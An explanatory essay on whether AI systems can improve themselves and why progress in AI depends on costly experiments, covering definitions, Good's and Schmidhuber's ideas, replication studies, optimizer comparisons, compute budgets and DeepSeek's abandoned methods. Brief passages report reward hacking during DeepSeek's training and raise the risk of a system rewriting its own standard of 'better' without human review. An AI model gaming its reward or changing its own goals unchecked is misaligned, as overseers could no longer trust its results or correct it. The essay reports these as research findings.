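# Can AI Improve Itself Today, and Why Does AI Progress Depend on Trial and Error?

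## What counts as AI self-improvement?

AI self-improvement is a lasting change that an AI system makes to itself or its successor that raises later performance. AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, and some improve parts of themselves. There is little public evidence for the stronger idea of a self-improvement loop that sustains itself and accelerates. Better AI still comes mostly from running experiments and keeping the changes that work.

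Recent descriptions of AI self-improvement broadly agree. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived but could do so "before most institutions are prepared" (Der Spiegel, 2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a literature survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), found systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change, but nothing that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

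Published evidence is thin partly because outsiders have limited access. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of forecasters, policy experts and researchers from the leading companies. According to the report, outsiders depend almost entirely on the patchy information the companies choose to release. A lack of published evidence therefore means less here than it would in an open science.

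### Making a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, begins as a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers have the network predict the next token, a word or piece of one, throughout an enormous collection of text. Each error shifts the weights a little. In a further step, which the Belfer Center at Harvard lists in its glossary as instruction tuning, developers use examples of tasks with correct responses to train the model to follow requests.

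Developers next train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to a version of this method in which a program can check the answer. The tasks are set in what developers call environments. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout, for which an expert in such deals designs a simulated workplace with a data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success. According to the blogger, AI companies buy thousands of environments like this.

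The last piece is the harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines it as everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including prompts, tools, memory and the code that connects them. A harness is mostly text and code, so an agent can read and edit its own harness without changing the model's weights.

Progress on all of this depends on research labour, compute and data. Toner and colleagues divide the labour between scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power, and engineers, who write the code, keep experiments from crashing and look for bugs. AI has so far helped most with the engineering, but it also produces data. One company employee at the workshop said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than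 he could have made alone. Compute is harder for AI systems to supply. They can help design chips or make better use of them, but every experiment they run uses some of the compute already available.

### Four things that share a name

A coding agent fixing a bug might draft a repair, run the tests, read the error message and try again until the tests pass. The final repair is better than the first draft because the agent spent longer on it. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that using extra computing when a model answers can improve results more than spending the same computing on a larger model. But the agent is unchanged when it starts on the next bug. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies such cases by which object changed. Even if the engineers keep the repaired program for years, the agent has not improved unless its weights or its harness changed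 too.

Suppose the agent adds a note to its memory file that this codebase needs a certain check before the tests will run. Every later session loads the note, so the change lasts. A system can also change its weights. In a method named STaR, a model writes worked solutions, a filter discards the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. Either kind of change counts as self-improvement if later performance goes up, which isn't guaranteed. Liu and colleagues warn that successive modifications can interfere with one another and degrade abilities the system already had.

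A third case is AI helping people build the next model. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI as saying that its staff used early versions of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones. By May 2026, Claude was reportedly writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. In this case, the AI helps improve a different system rather than itself, and people decide what goes into that system.

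Recursive self-improvement asks for more, and a little notation from Liu and colleagues helps to pin it down. They write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where k counts the rounds, X is the thing under revision, Φ is the feedback on how well it did, and I is the improver, the procedure that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the memory-file example X is the harness, and I stays the same however many notes pile up. The process becomes recursive when I is itself among the things that get better, so that the next round starts with a stronger improver. A hundred rounds of progress under an unchanged improver are just a long optimisation run. A rising score is compatible with both, so telling them apart takes a direct test of the improver.

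Others draw the line differently. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" for full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead requires that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, and it allows people, agents, automated evaluators and computers to run the cycle together. A fully automated laboratory might make steady progress that never accelerates, and so meet only AISI's definition. The second definition could also cover a laboratory full of people, if each model made them better at building the next. That definition is more useful for judging whether AI progress makes further progress easier.

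### Good's argument and Schmidhuber's machine

The idea of such a loop is older than any system that could attempt it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth).

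The argument concerns what a machine could design. It leaves out how many designs the machine would have to build and discard, how long each trial would take, and whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. Good did not claim to know how the later machines would work, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Later writers made the idea more precise. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s described a "seed AI" whose self-improvement increases its ability to improve itself as well as its performance on tasks. The strictest version comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program with one part that works on whatever task the machine faces and another that searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe the hardware,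 the program's own initial code, the resources each operation uses and whatever is known about the environment. The axioms also define the machine's utility, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher then generates candidate rewrites of the program, each paired with an attempted proof that switching to the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program alone. The machine keeps its code unchanged until a proof succeeds, then makes the switch. The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

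If the machine leaves its program alone, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that it should switch now therefore also proves that waiting for a better rewrite is not worth it. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck on a change that looks good locally but blocks a better one, at least relative to its axioms and resources.

Schmidhuber also acknowledged that even a machine with unlimited computing must skip improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A realistic machine must also skip any improvement whose proof would take more time or memory than it has. For a modern language model, these limits exclude nearly every improvement of interest. Whether a new training recipe yields a better model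 depends on billions of weights, the training text and what people will later ask of the model, and nobody has axioms from which the answer follows. A stronger theorem prover would not fix this, because it would still lack the true premises about the world that a proof needs.

### From proof to testing

So developers make a change, or let an agent make it, then test the changed system on a set of tasks and keep the change if the score rises. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on benchmark results instead of proof.

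Testing makes self-modification possible for systems that nobody can analyse mathematically. But while a proof would rule out a bad change in advance, a test reveals it only after someone has built and run the modified system, and then only on the tasks in the test. Much also depends on who or what scores the test. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's own assessment of its work, and they observe that the higher a signal ranks, the stronger the demonstrated self-improvement. Self-training works in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and degrades where none can. They cite an influential earlier finding that language models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Most newer systems therefore base their self-criticism on something external,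 such as the result of running the code.

Improvement without trial and error, here called automatic gains, would follow from capability alone, without search, failed attempts or outside checks. A sufficiently clever system would see the better design and write it down. Even the Gödel machine, which given its axioms never adopts a bad change, doesn't improve this way. It works through one proof technique after another, and most of them can be expected to lead nowhere. A quick reading of Good can still leave the impression that self-improvement would be automatic.

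Self-improvement can still be recursive when gains are not automatic, though. Even if nine out of ten attempts fail, gains can compound as long as the successes reduce the resources needed for the next round of attempts or make those attempts better chosen.

### The dispute over the word "self"

Some critics think the word "self" is misleading. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) grants that models generate training data, debug the code that trains their successors and help to evaluate them. But people still define the training loop from outside, choose its objectives and validate its data, so Pickering prefers the term "AI-assisted development". People also pay for the computing and can stop the run. Toner and colleagues report a related view, that AI in the research workflow is a mundane extension of earlier tools, comparable to the move from machine code to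 modern programming languages. Programmers used those languages to write better ones without calling it self-improvement.

The objection accurately describes most current practice. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates a change: a person who reviews each one, an automatic signal whose results people audit, or no human at all. Nearly all the work they surveyed falls in the middle group. They also distinguish two things people still do at the top of the process, judging whether a result is good and choosing what is worth evaluating. Better automatic checks can help people judge results, but the ranking of checks that Chen and colleagues propose doesn't help them choose what to evaluate.

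The objection matters less to whether progress compounds. Good's machine also designed other machines rather than rewriting itself. If people keep choosing the goals while AI does a growing share of everything else, each model can still speed up the development of the next. How much the human role limits the pace is an empirical question, and claims of autonomous self-improvement should state how much people are involved and where, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends.

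Salvaggio raises a different objection. Today's agents are many instances of the same trained model, and Salvaggio argues that a closed loop of them would lack the varied input that real amplification needs, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Some of the failures that Chen and colleagues catalogue look like this, such as model collapse, in which a model deteriorates from training on its own output. However, they trace such failures to weak checking, and a proof checker or test suite can supply an outside signal without a person present. They consider the most consequential case to be a system that also rewrites its own definition of "better" with nobody reviewing the result, since it would have no fixed outside standard to guide it.

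## Why must better models be found by experiment?

Testing a change usually means training a model with it, and most changes don't help. Developers therefore start with small trials, move to larger ones only if a change keeps helping, and spend much of their computing budget on models that nobody outside the company will use.

### From an idea to a training run

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reports that they spend relatively little time choosing a direction, although a project's productivity depends heavily on that choice. Epoch AI's later study, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), divides research work into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI lists deciding whether a training recipe deserves a larger run as one of the tasks that take "taste".

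Companies seldom publish a whole cycle. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes one for reinforcement learning, in which a model with 8 billion weights was trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers measured progress by the share of correct attempts at 1,000 problems held back from training.

Researchers first tested candidate changes one at a time, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). They kept these runs short because some changes made training unstable beyond that point, and they ran the stable changes for longer. One of the most valuable changes was using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the estimated ceiling on the success rate from 52% to 61%. In this kind of training, some processors generate the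 model's attempts while others update its weights, and small rounding differences cause them to calculate different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic reduces this mismatch.

Next, Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL. A change that helps alone may add nothing once other changes are in place, so they trained further versions that each left out one component, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run. They committed to a run of 100,000 GPU-hours only after these tests. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, over four times as many as that largest run. Every ingredient of ScaleRL already existed when they started, and the computing went into finding out which ones to use together.

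Pretraining proceeds similarly, and the model gets larger with each trial. Developers often call the last experiments before a final training run "derisking runs".

### Changes that fail to transfer

Developers have no theory that predicts which changes will help, so they rely on intuition to choose what to try. The best evidence of how often their intuition is wrong comes from studies that ran the same test on many published improvements.

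Nearly all language models are Transformers, a network design from 2017 in which each token draws information from other tokens through attention. Researchers have proposed many modifications, usually with results showing a gain. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than forty of these modifications in a single codebase at Google. They trained each version on the same web text and compared the results on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. The standard model had about 223 million weights.

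Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple formula applied to each number inside the network), or they made the model larger or slower. Other successful ones came from people who had worked in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the test, which suggests that an improvement can depend on details of the surrounding code that no paper describes.

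Narang and colleagues checked whether they had built the modifications wrongly. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct. The team also checked whether each modification needed its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They tried 25 configurations of one promising design, the Universal Transformer, and only two beat the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182.

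Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They compared 19 modifications with a standard model of 1.2 billion weights (their headline count of 20 includes the standard model itself). Across 12 benchmarks, six modifications scored better than the standard model, six scored worse, and seven showed no clear difference. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the six improvements were still statistically significant.

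One of those two, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion weights. Training broke down at about the same point in all three attempts. It failed because HybridNorm rescales the numbers inside the network at a place where their spread grows from layer to layer. The smaller model had 24 layers and trained without trouble, while the larger had 28. Researchers had described this instability in 2020, but nobody could tell from the mechanism in advance that the limit lay between 24 and 28 layers.

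The kind of change didn't predict the outcome either. Attention normally uses a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into shares that add up to one. The best modification at 1.2 billion weights, Softpick, altered softmax so that small shares became exactly zero. The worst, Sigmoid Attention, replaced softmax with another function and lost 16 percentage points of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had put them in the same category, as "hard" departures from softmax. They could explain afterwards that Softpick worked where Sigmoid Attention didn't because it still lets the model concentrate on a single earlier token, but they needed the experiment to know that this was the feature that mattered.

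Small trials can still weed out bad ideas, but they are less reliable for picking the best of the good ones. All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion weights beat the standard model there too, and two that had done badly in small trials did badly again. But among the models that finished, Softpick fell from first to sixth, while a combination of two other changes rose from seventh to first. The new order is uncertain, because each method was run only once, as was the standard model they were all compared with.

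Both studies probably overstate how many of the ideas were bad, because they held the settings fixed and a modification might need different ones. Narang and colleagues answer that a useful improvement should not be so sensitive to settings. That standard is reasonable for a component that thousands of people will add to their own code, but a frontier developer can justify tuning a difficult method if the gain is large enough.

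### The optimizer dispute

The importance of tuning is clearest for optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. Newer ones such as Muon and Soap treat the weights of a layer as a grid and use relations between its rows and columns. Their inventors mostly reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW.

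In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally hard, changing one setting at a time until no further change helped. They measured each rival's speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the rival needed.

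Much of the advantage reported for other optimizers came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. In a recipe that many earlier papers had used for their AdamW comparison, changing the learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. No other optimizer trained models more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, the model trained with Muon averaged 67.0% on a set of benchmarks, and the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2%. A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

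The rankings Wen and colleagues found also depended on the training conditions and on when in a run they compared the optimizers. Two optimizers could change places near the end of a run, as the learning rate fell. Muon led when the models trained on relatively little text for their size, and Soap overtook it when they trained on much more. Doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over a simpler method. Semenov and colleagues, in another benchmark from the same year, had ranked two simpler methods ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how much text each team processed per step, which depended partly on how many chips each team had.

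*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) challenges the finding that the advantage shrinks as models grow. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and report checking the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. Qiu, Chen and colleagues derived rules for how each optimizer's settings should change as a model grows. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but the speed-up vanished as the models grew when the wrong rules were used.

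Small mistakes in tuning matter so much because loss falls very slowly as computing increases. A common approximation is

L ∝ C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computing used for training and α can be as low as 0.05. For small changes, the percentage change in computing is the percentage change in loss divided by α. A difference of 2% in loss therefore corresponds to about 40% more computing, as Qiu and colleagues point out, which is as large as the whole advantage in dispute.

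Theory helped Qiu and colleagues compare optimizers fairly, but it did not predict which would perform best. They started from a mathematical analysis of very wide networks, which predicts how the learning rate should change with width. Adjusting the rate this way worked better than keeping it the same at every width, but for some optimizers the best rate still drifted at realistic widths, so they had to add corrections and test them.

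Later evidence suggests that Muon's advantage lasts. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reviews conflicting results, including an estimate that Muon can be up to twice as efficient as AdamW. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text as Muon to do equally well, and the ratio stayed roughly constant as the models trained for longer. But that experiment varied the length of training, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen the advantage shrink as models got larger. The Chinese developer Moonshot had by then used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. Its success shows that the method can work at that size, but measuring the speed-up would take a second, equally expensive run with AdamW.

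### How noise produces false winners

Even with the same recipe, two training runs give different scores, because each starts from different random weights and processes the text in a different order. Zhao and colleagues trained their standard model three times and found that its accuracy was about 48%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. They concluded that a claimed gain of less than about half a point could easily be luck. Seven of their 19 modifications fell into that range.

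Noise also makes it hard to tell how changes combine. At 1.2 billion weights, models with either the QK-Norm or the Selective Attention modification scored about half a point above the standard model, but a model with both scored only a quarter of a point above it. The two changes may interfere with each other, or chance may have raised or lowered the score of one of the three runs.

The problem grows with the number of ideas. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, of which 5 truly improve the model by 1% and 95 do nothing. The noise in each test is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%, the unmodified model's score is known exactly, and the laboratory keeps any idea that raises the measured score by at least 1%.

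A useless idea passes if luck alone adds 1% or more, which happens 15.9% of the time, so about 15 of the 95 useless ideas pass. A useful idea passes unless luck lowers its result, so on average 2.5 of the 5 useful ideas pass. The laboratory now has between 17 and 18 apparent improvements, and about 86% of them are useless.

The scores of the ideas that passed are misleading too, because most of them passed by luck. On average, these ideas appear to improve the model by about 1.6%. If their gains added up, the laboratory would expect an improvement of about 27% from combining them all but would get 2.5%.

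It can respond in several ways:

| Procedure | Total runs | Useless ideas kept | Useful ideas kept | Useful share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, keep at +1% | 100 | 15.1 | 2.5 | 14% |
| One test, keep at +2% | 100 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 27% |
| Retest the first winners once, keep at +1% | 118 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 34% |
| Retest the first winners four times, keep if the average is at least +0.5% | 170 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 47% |

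A single retest takes only 18 more runs and removes most of the false winners. But each remaining useful idea has only an even chance of passing again, so the retest also removes about half of those. Averaging four retests halves the noise, which lets the laboratory lower the passing threshold and keep most of its good ideas, but this takes about 70 extra runs. Neither approach recovers the 2.5 useful ideas that failed the first test, and in practice the laboratory would never learn that it had lost them.

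Better ideas also help. If 20 of the 100 ideas were useful, the first test would pass 10 of them along with about 13 useless ones, so 44% of the ideas that passed would be useful even before a retest. A researcher or AI system with better judgement about what to try can therefore save computing even if each test needs as much as before.

Zhao and colleagues faced the same problem with 19 comparisons. If none of the modifications had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 62%. They corrected for this with a stricter threshold, like the one in the second row of the table, but it may have rejected real gains. Four modifications that looked better than the standard model missed the threshold, and all four later beat the standard model at 3 billion weights.

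Repeating a test at the same model size cannot reveal that an idea fails only in larger models, as HybridNorm did. Retesting in a larger model checks both whether the first result was luck and whether it holds at that scale, but each run takes more compute.

The choice of score can also mislead. Sigmoid Attention's loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its accuracy fell by 16 points. Another modification, AttnRes, raised the loss by 13% but lowered accuracy by only 6 points. Ranking the two by loss would therefore favor the less accurate model. Zhao and colleagues found this mismatch mainly in changes to the output of attention, and they don't take it as a reason to distrust loss in general.

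### What the trials cost

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their computing. The best-known estimate concerns OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. According to those documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and counted $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research computing in 2024 and $5 billion for research and development altogether.

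Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For most of the others, it estimated the number of calculations and converted that into a price. The final runs together came to about $500 million, or 10% of the total.

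Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 22.6% of research and development computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over the twelve months covered. Final runs therefore took a minority of this computing at companies with very different budgets, though three companies are a small sample.

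The other 80 to 90% paid for experiments, but also for synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released. Nobody outside the companies knows the split. The figures also measure money rather than calculations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, because chips stand idle while researchers debug, restart failed jobs or wait for the next run. Experiments' share of the calculations is therefore probably smaller than their share of the spending.

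Denain and Wu also looked at whether companies that trail the frontier can skip some of the search by copying what already works. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and most of MiniMax's difference comes from one family of video models.

These estimates stop in 2025. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development would reach about $9 billion that year, but the projection does not separate final runs from the rest. Denain and Wu say the main obstacle to covering more companies is the lack of reliable spending data.

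### What scaling laws predict

One fairly predictable part of model development is the effect of training the same recipe with more computing. The loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, which developers can fit to small runs and extend to larger ones. With the exponent of 0.05 from the optimizer studies, doubling the computing lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and using ten times as much lowers it by about 11%.

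Developers rely on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats better text prediction as the main source of AI progress and publishes the company's own record of pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where models learn much of how to write code and solve scientific problems.

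A scaling law holds the training recipe fixed, so it can't predict a better one. OpenAI's record gives the loss of 13 models on the same unseen code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since then. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted the change. The loss figures alone don't separate the effect of more computing from that of better methods.

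For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount C of computing, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the method approaches. C_mid is the computing needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Under this formula, a small trial can favour the wrong method. Suppose two hypothetical methods both start at 20%, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there from its starting score after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 6,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 40% to 36%. They draw level at 10,000, and after 100,000 the second leads by 58% to 49%. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals among real methods. They also found that several popular techniques believed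 to raise the ceiling mostly changed how quickly a model approached it.

Fitting a curve to each method's early results can identify, before the full run, a method that improves slowly at first but eventually performs well. But researchers must first train with the new method long enough to fit the curve. Khatri and colleagues discarded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run as too erratic, and they forecast the 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first 50,000 GPU-hours.

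*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this kind of curve alongside a simpler one in which the success rate rises with the logarithm of computing. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Their forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computing already used, but those for coding and planning were more erratic. A method's ceiling usually becomes visible only late in training, when the success rate levels off, and most research teams can't afford to train that long.

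## How often do research paths fail, and how uneven is progress?

There is no public count of failed research paths in AI, and companies seldom write about the ones they give up. Tests of Transformer modifications showed that most single changes to a model bring little or no improvement, but a research path is a larger commitment that may take a team months. In the few documented cases, paths often failed because of a condition that could later change, such as the size of the model or the quality of an automatic grader. Among the successes, a handful of changes account for most of the measured gains, even though a chart of overall progress can look almost straight.

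### Two methods that DeepSeek abandoned

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes two approaches that didn't work.

One idea DeepSeek dropped was a process reward model, a separate model that grades each step of a solution. If a model makes a mistake in the third line of a long calculation, grading each line would show where it went wrong, which a grade on the final answer doesn't. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses R1 as a case study, lists DeepSeek's reasons for dropping the idea. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the judge led to reward hacking, in which the model in training learns to get high grades instead of solving the problem. DeepSeek would also have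 had to keep retraining the judge.

DeepSeek encountered reward hacking when it trained a model using a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. In the final recipe, DeepSeek used such rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

The other abandoned approach was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the best Go programs. The program explores many possible continuations, uses a value model to estimate how promising each one is, and spends more effort on the better ones. The tree grows much faster for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, than for a Go program, which chooses among a few hundred legal moves at most. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point, but this could leave the model stuck on mediocre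 answers. The search also needed a value model that could score half-finished answers, which was hard to train. Without a good one, the language model couldn't keep improving by learning from its own searches.

The method that worked was simpler. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a program checked them, and training made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. DeepSeek tried the method on a model with 30 billion weights before moving to one with 660 billion. R1-Zero, the first version, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics contest for high-school students. Progress was uneven even within this run. Accuracy and answer length both jumped late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer.

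### A disappointing model and a mistaken rule

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a much larger effort, but chief executive Sam Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. The article also suggested that GPT-4.5 might be the company's last model without built-in reasoning.

GPT-4.5 was better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but it disappointed, mainly because another method had already produced a larger gain. Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces from his post, GPT-4o has a pretraining loss of about 0.904 and scores 127, while GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and scores 137. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released before GPT-4.5, scored 142.5 with the same pretraining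 loss as GPT-4o.

Some mistaken research paths seem sound for years. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended that as developers got more computing, they should increase the size of the model faster than the amount of text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla.

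*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews what went wrong. The 2020 team had worked with small models and left some weights out of its count. It had also used the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually, for every model size. The two rules perform about equally well in the range the team tested, but they diverge in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the old rule would have required about 3.7 times as much computing as the new one for the same result. Their estimate assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models.

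### When a dead end reopens

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. The company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training, and after GPT-4.5 some commentators thought that pretraining had reached a plateau. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss has fallen far faster since early 2026 than before.

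The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw isn't certain of this, but treats it as the default unless someone offers a better explanation. In March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly described the company's new model in similar terms. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, likewise thinks that pretraining kept improving through unglamorous work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training text, while reinforcement learning got the attention.

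Part of the revival could still be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen text for the comparison.

Reinforcement learning has also depended on scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that developers first enlarged language models because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* quotes Amodei and adds that, in open-source projects, reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining. Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's good attempts, so the model must already make some. A team that tested the method correctly on a weak model could still have concluded that it didn't work.

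*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has a simple formula for an extreme version of this dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithm quality and training compute are both 10, and together they give a model a capability of 100. Doubling algorithm quality to 20 changes nothing while compute stays at 10, so a laboratory that tested the new algorithm would discard it. If compute later rises to 20, capability reaches 400 with the new algorithm but only 200 with the old one. Real algorithms seldom behave so neatly, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that some could make small models worse while improving large ones.

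Whether a method works also depends on tools and settings. DeepSeek's objections to grading each step would weaken if the grading model were harder to exploit or took little compute to retrain. Researchers long thought that SGD, one of the simplest optimizers, was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small gap with the right settings, but they could hardly get SGD to work when the model processed more than 128 examples per step. So the original view of SGD was too broad, but SGD remains impractical for large runs that process many examples at once.

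### A few changes bring most of the gains

The nanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model, GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on the same hardware. Its public records, which began in May 2024, include both small and large improvements. By early 2026, 77 records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, an average reduction of 4.4% per record.

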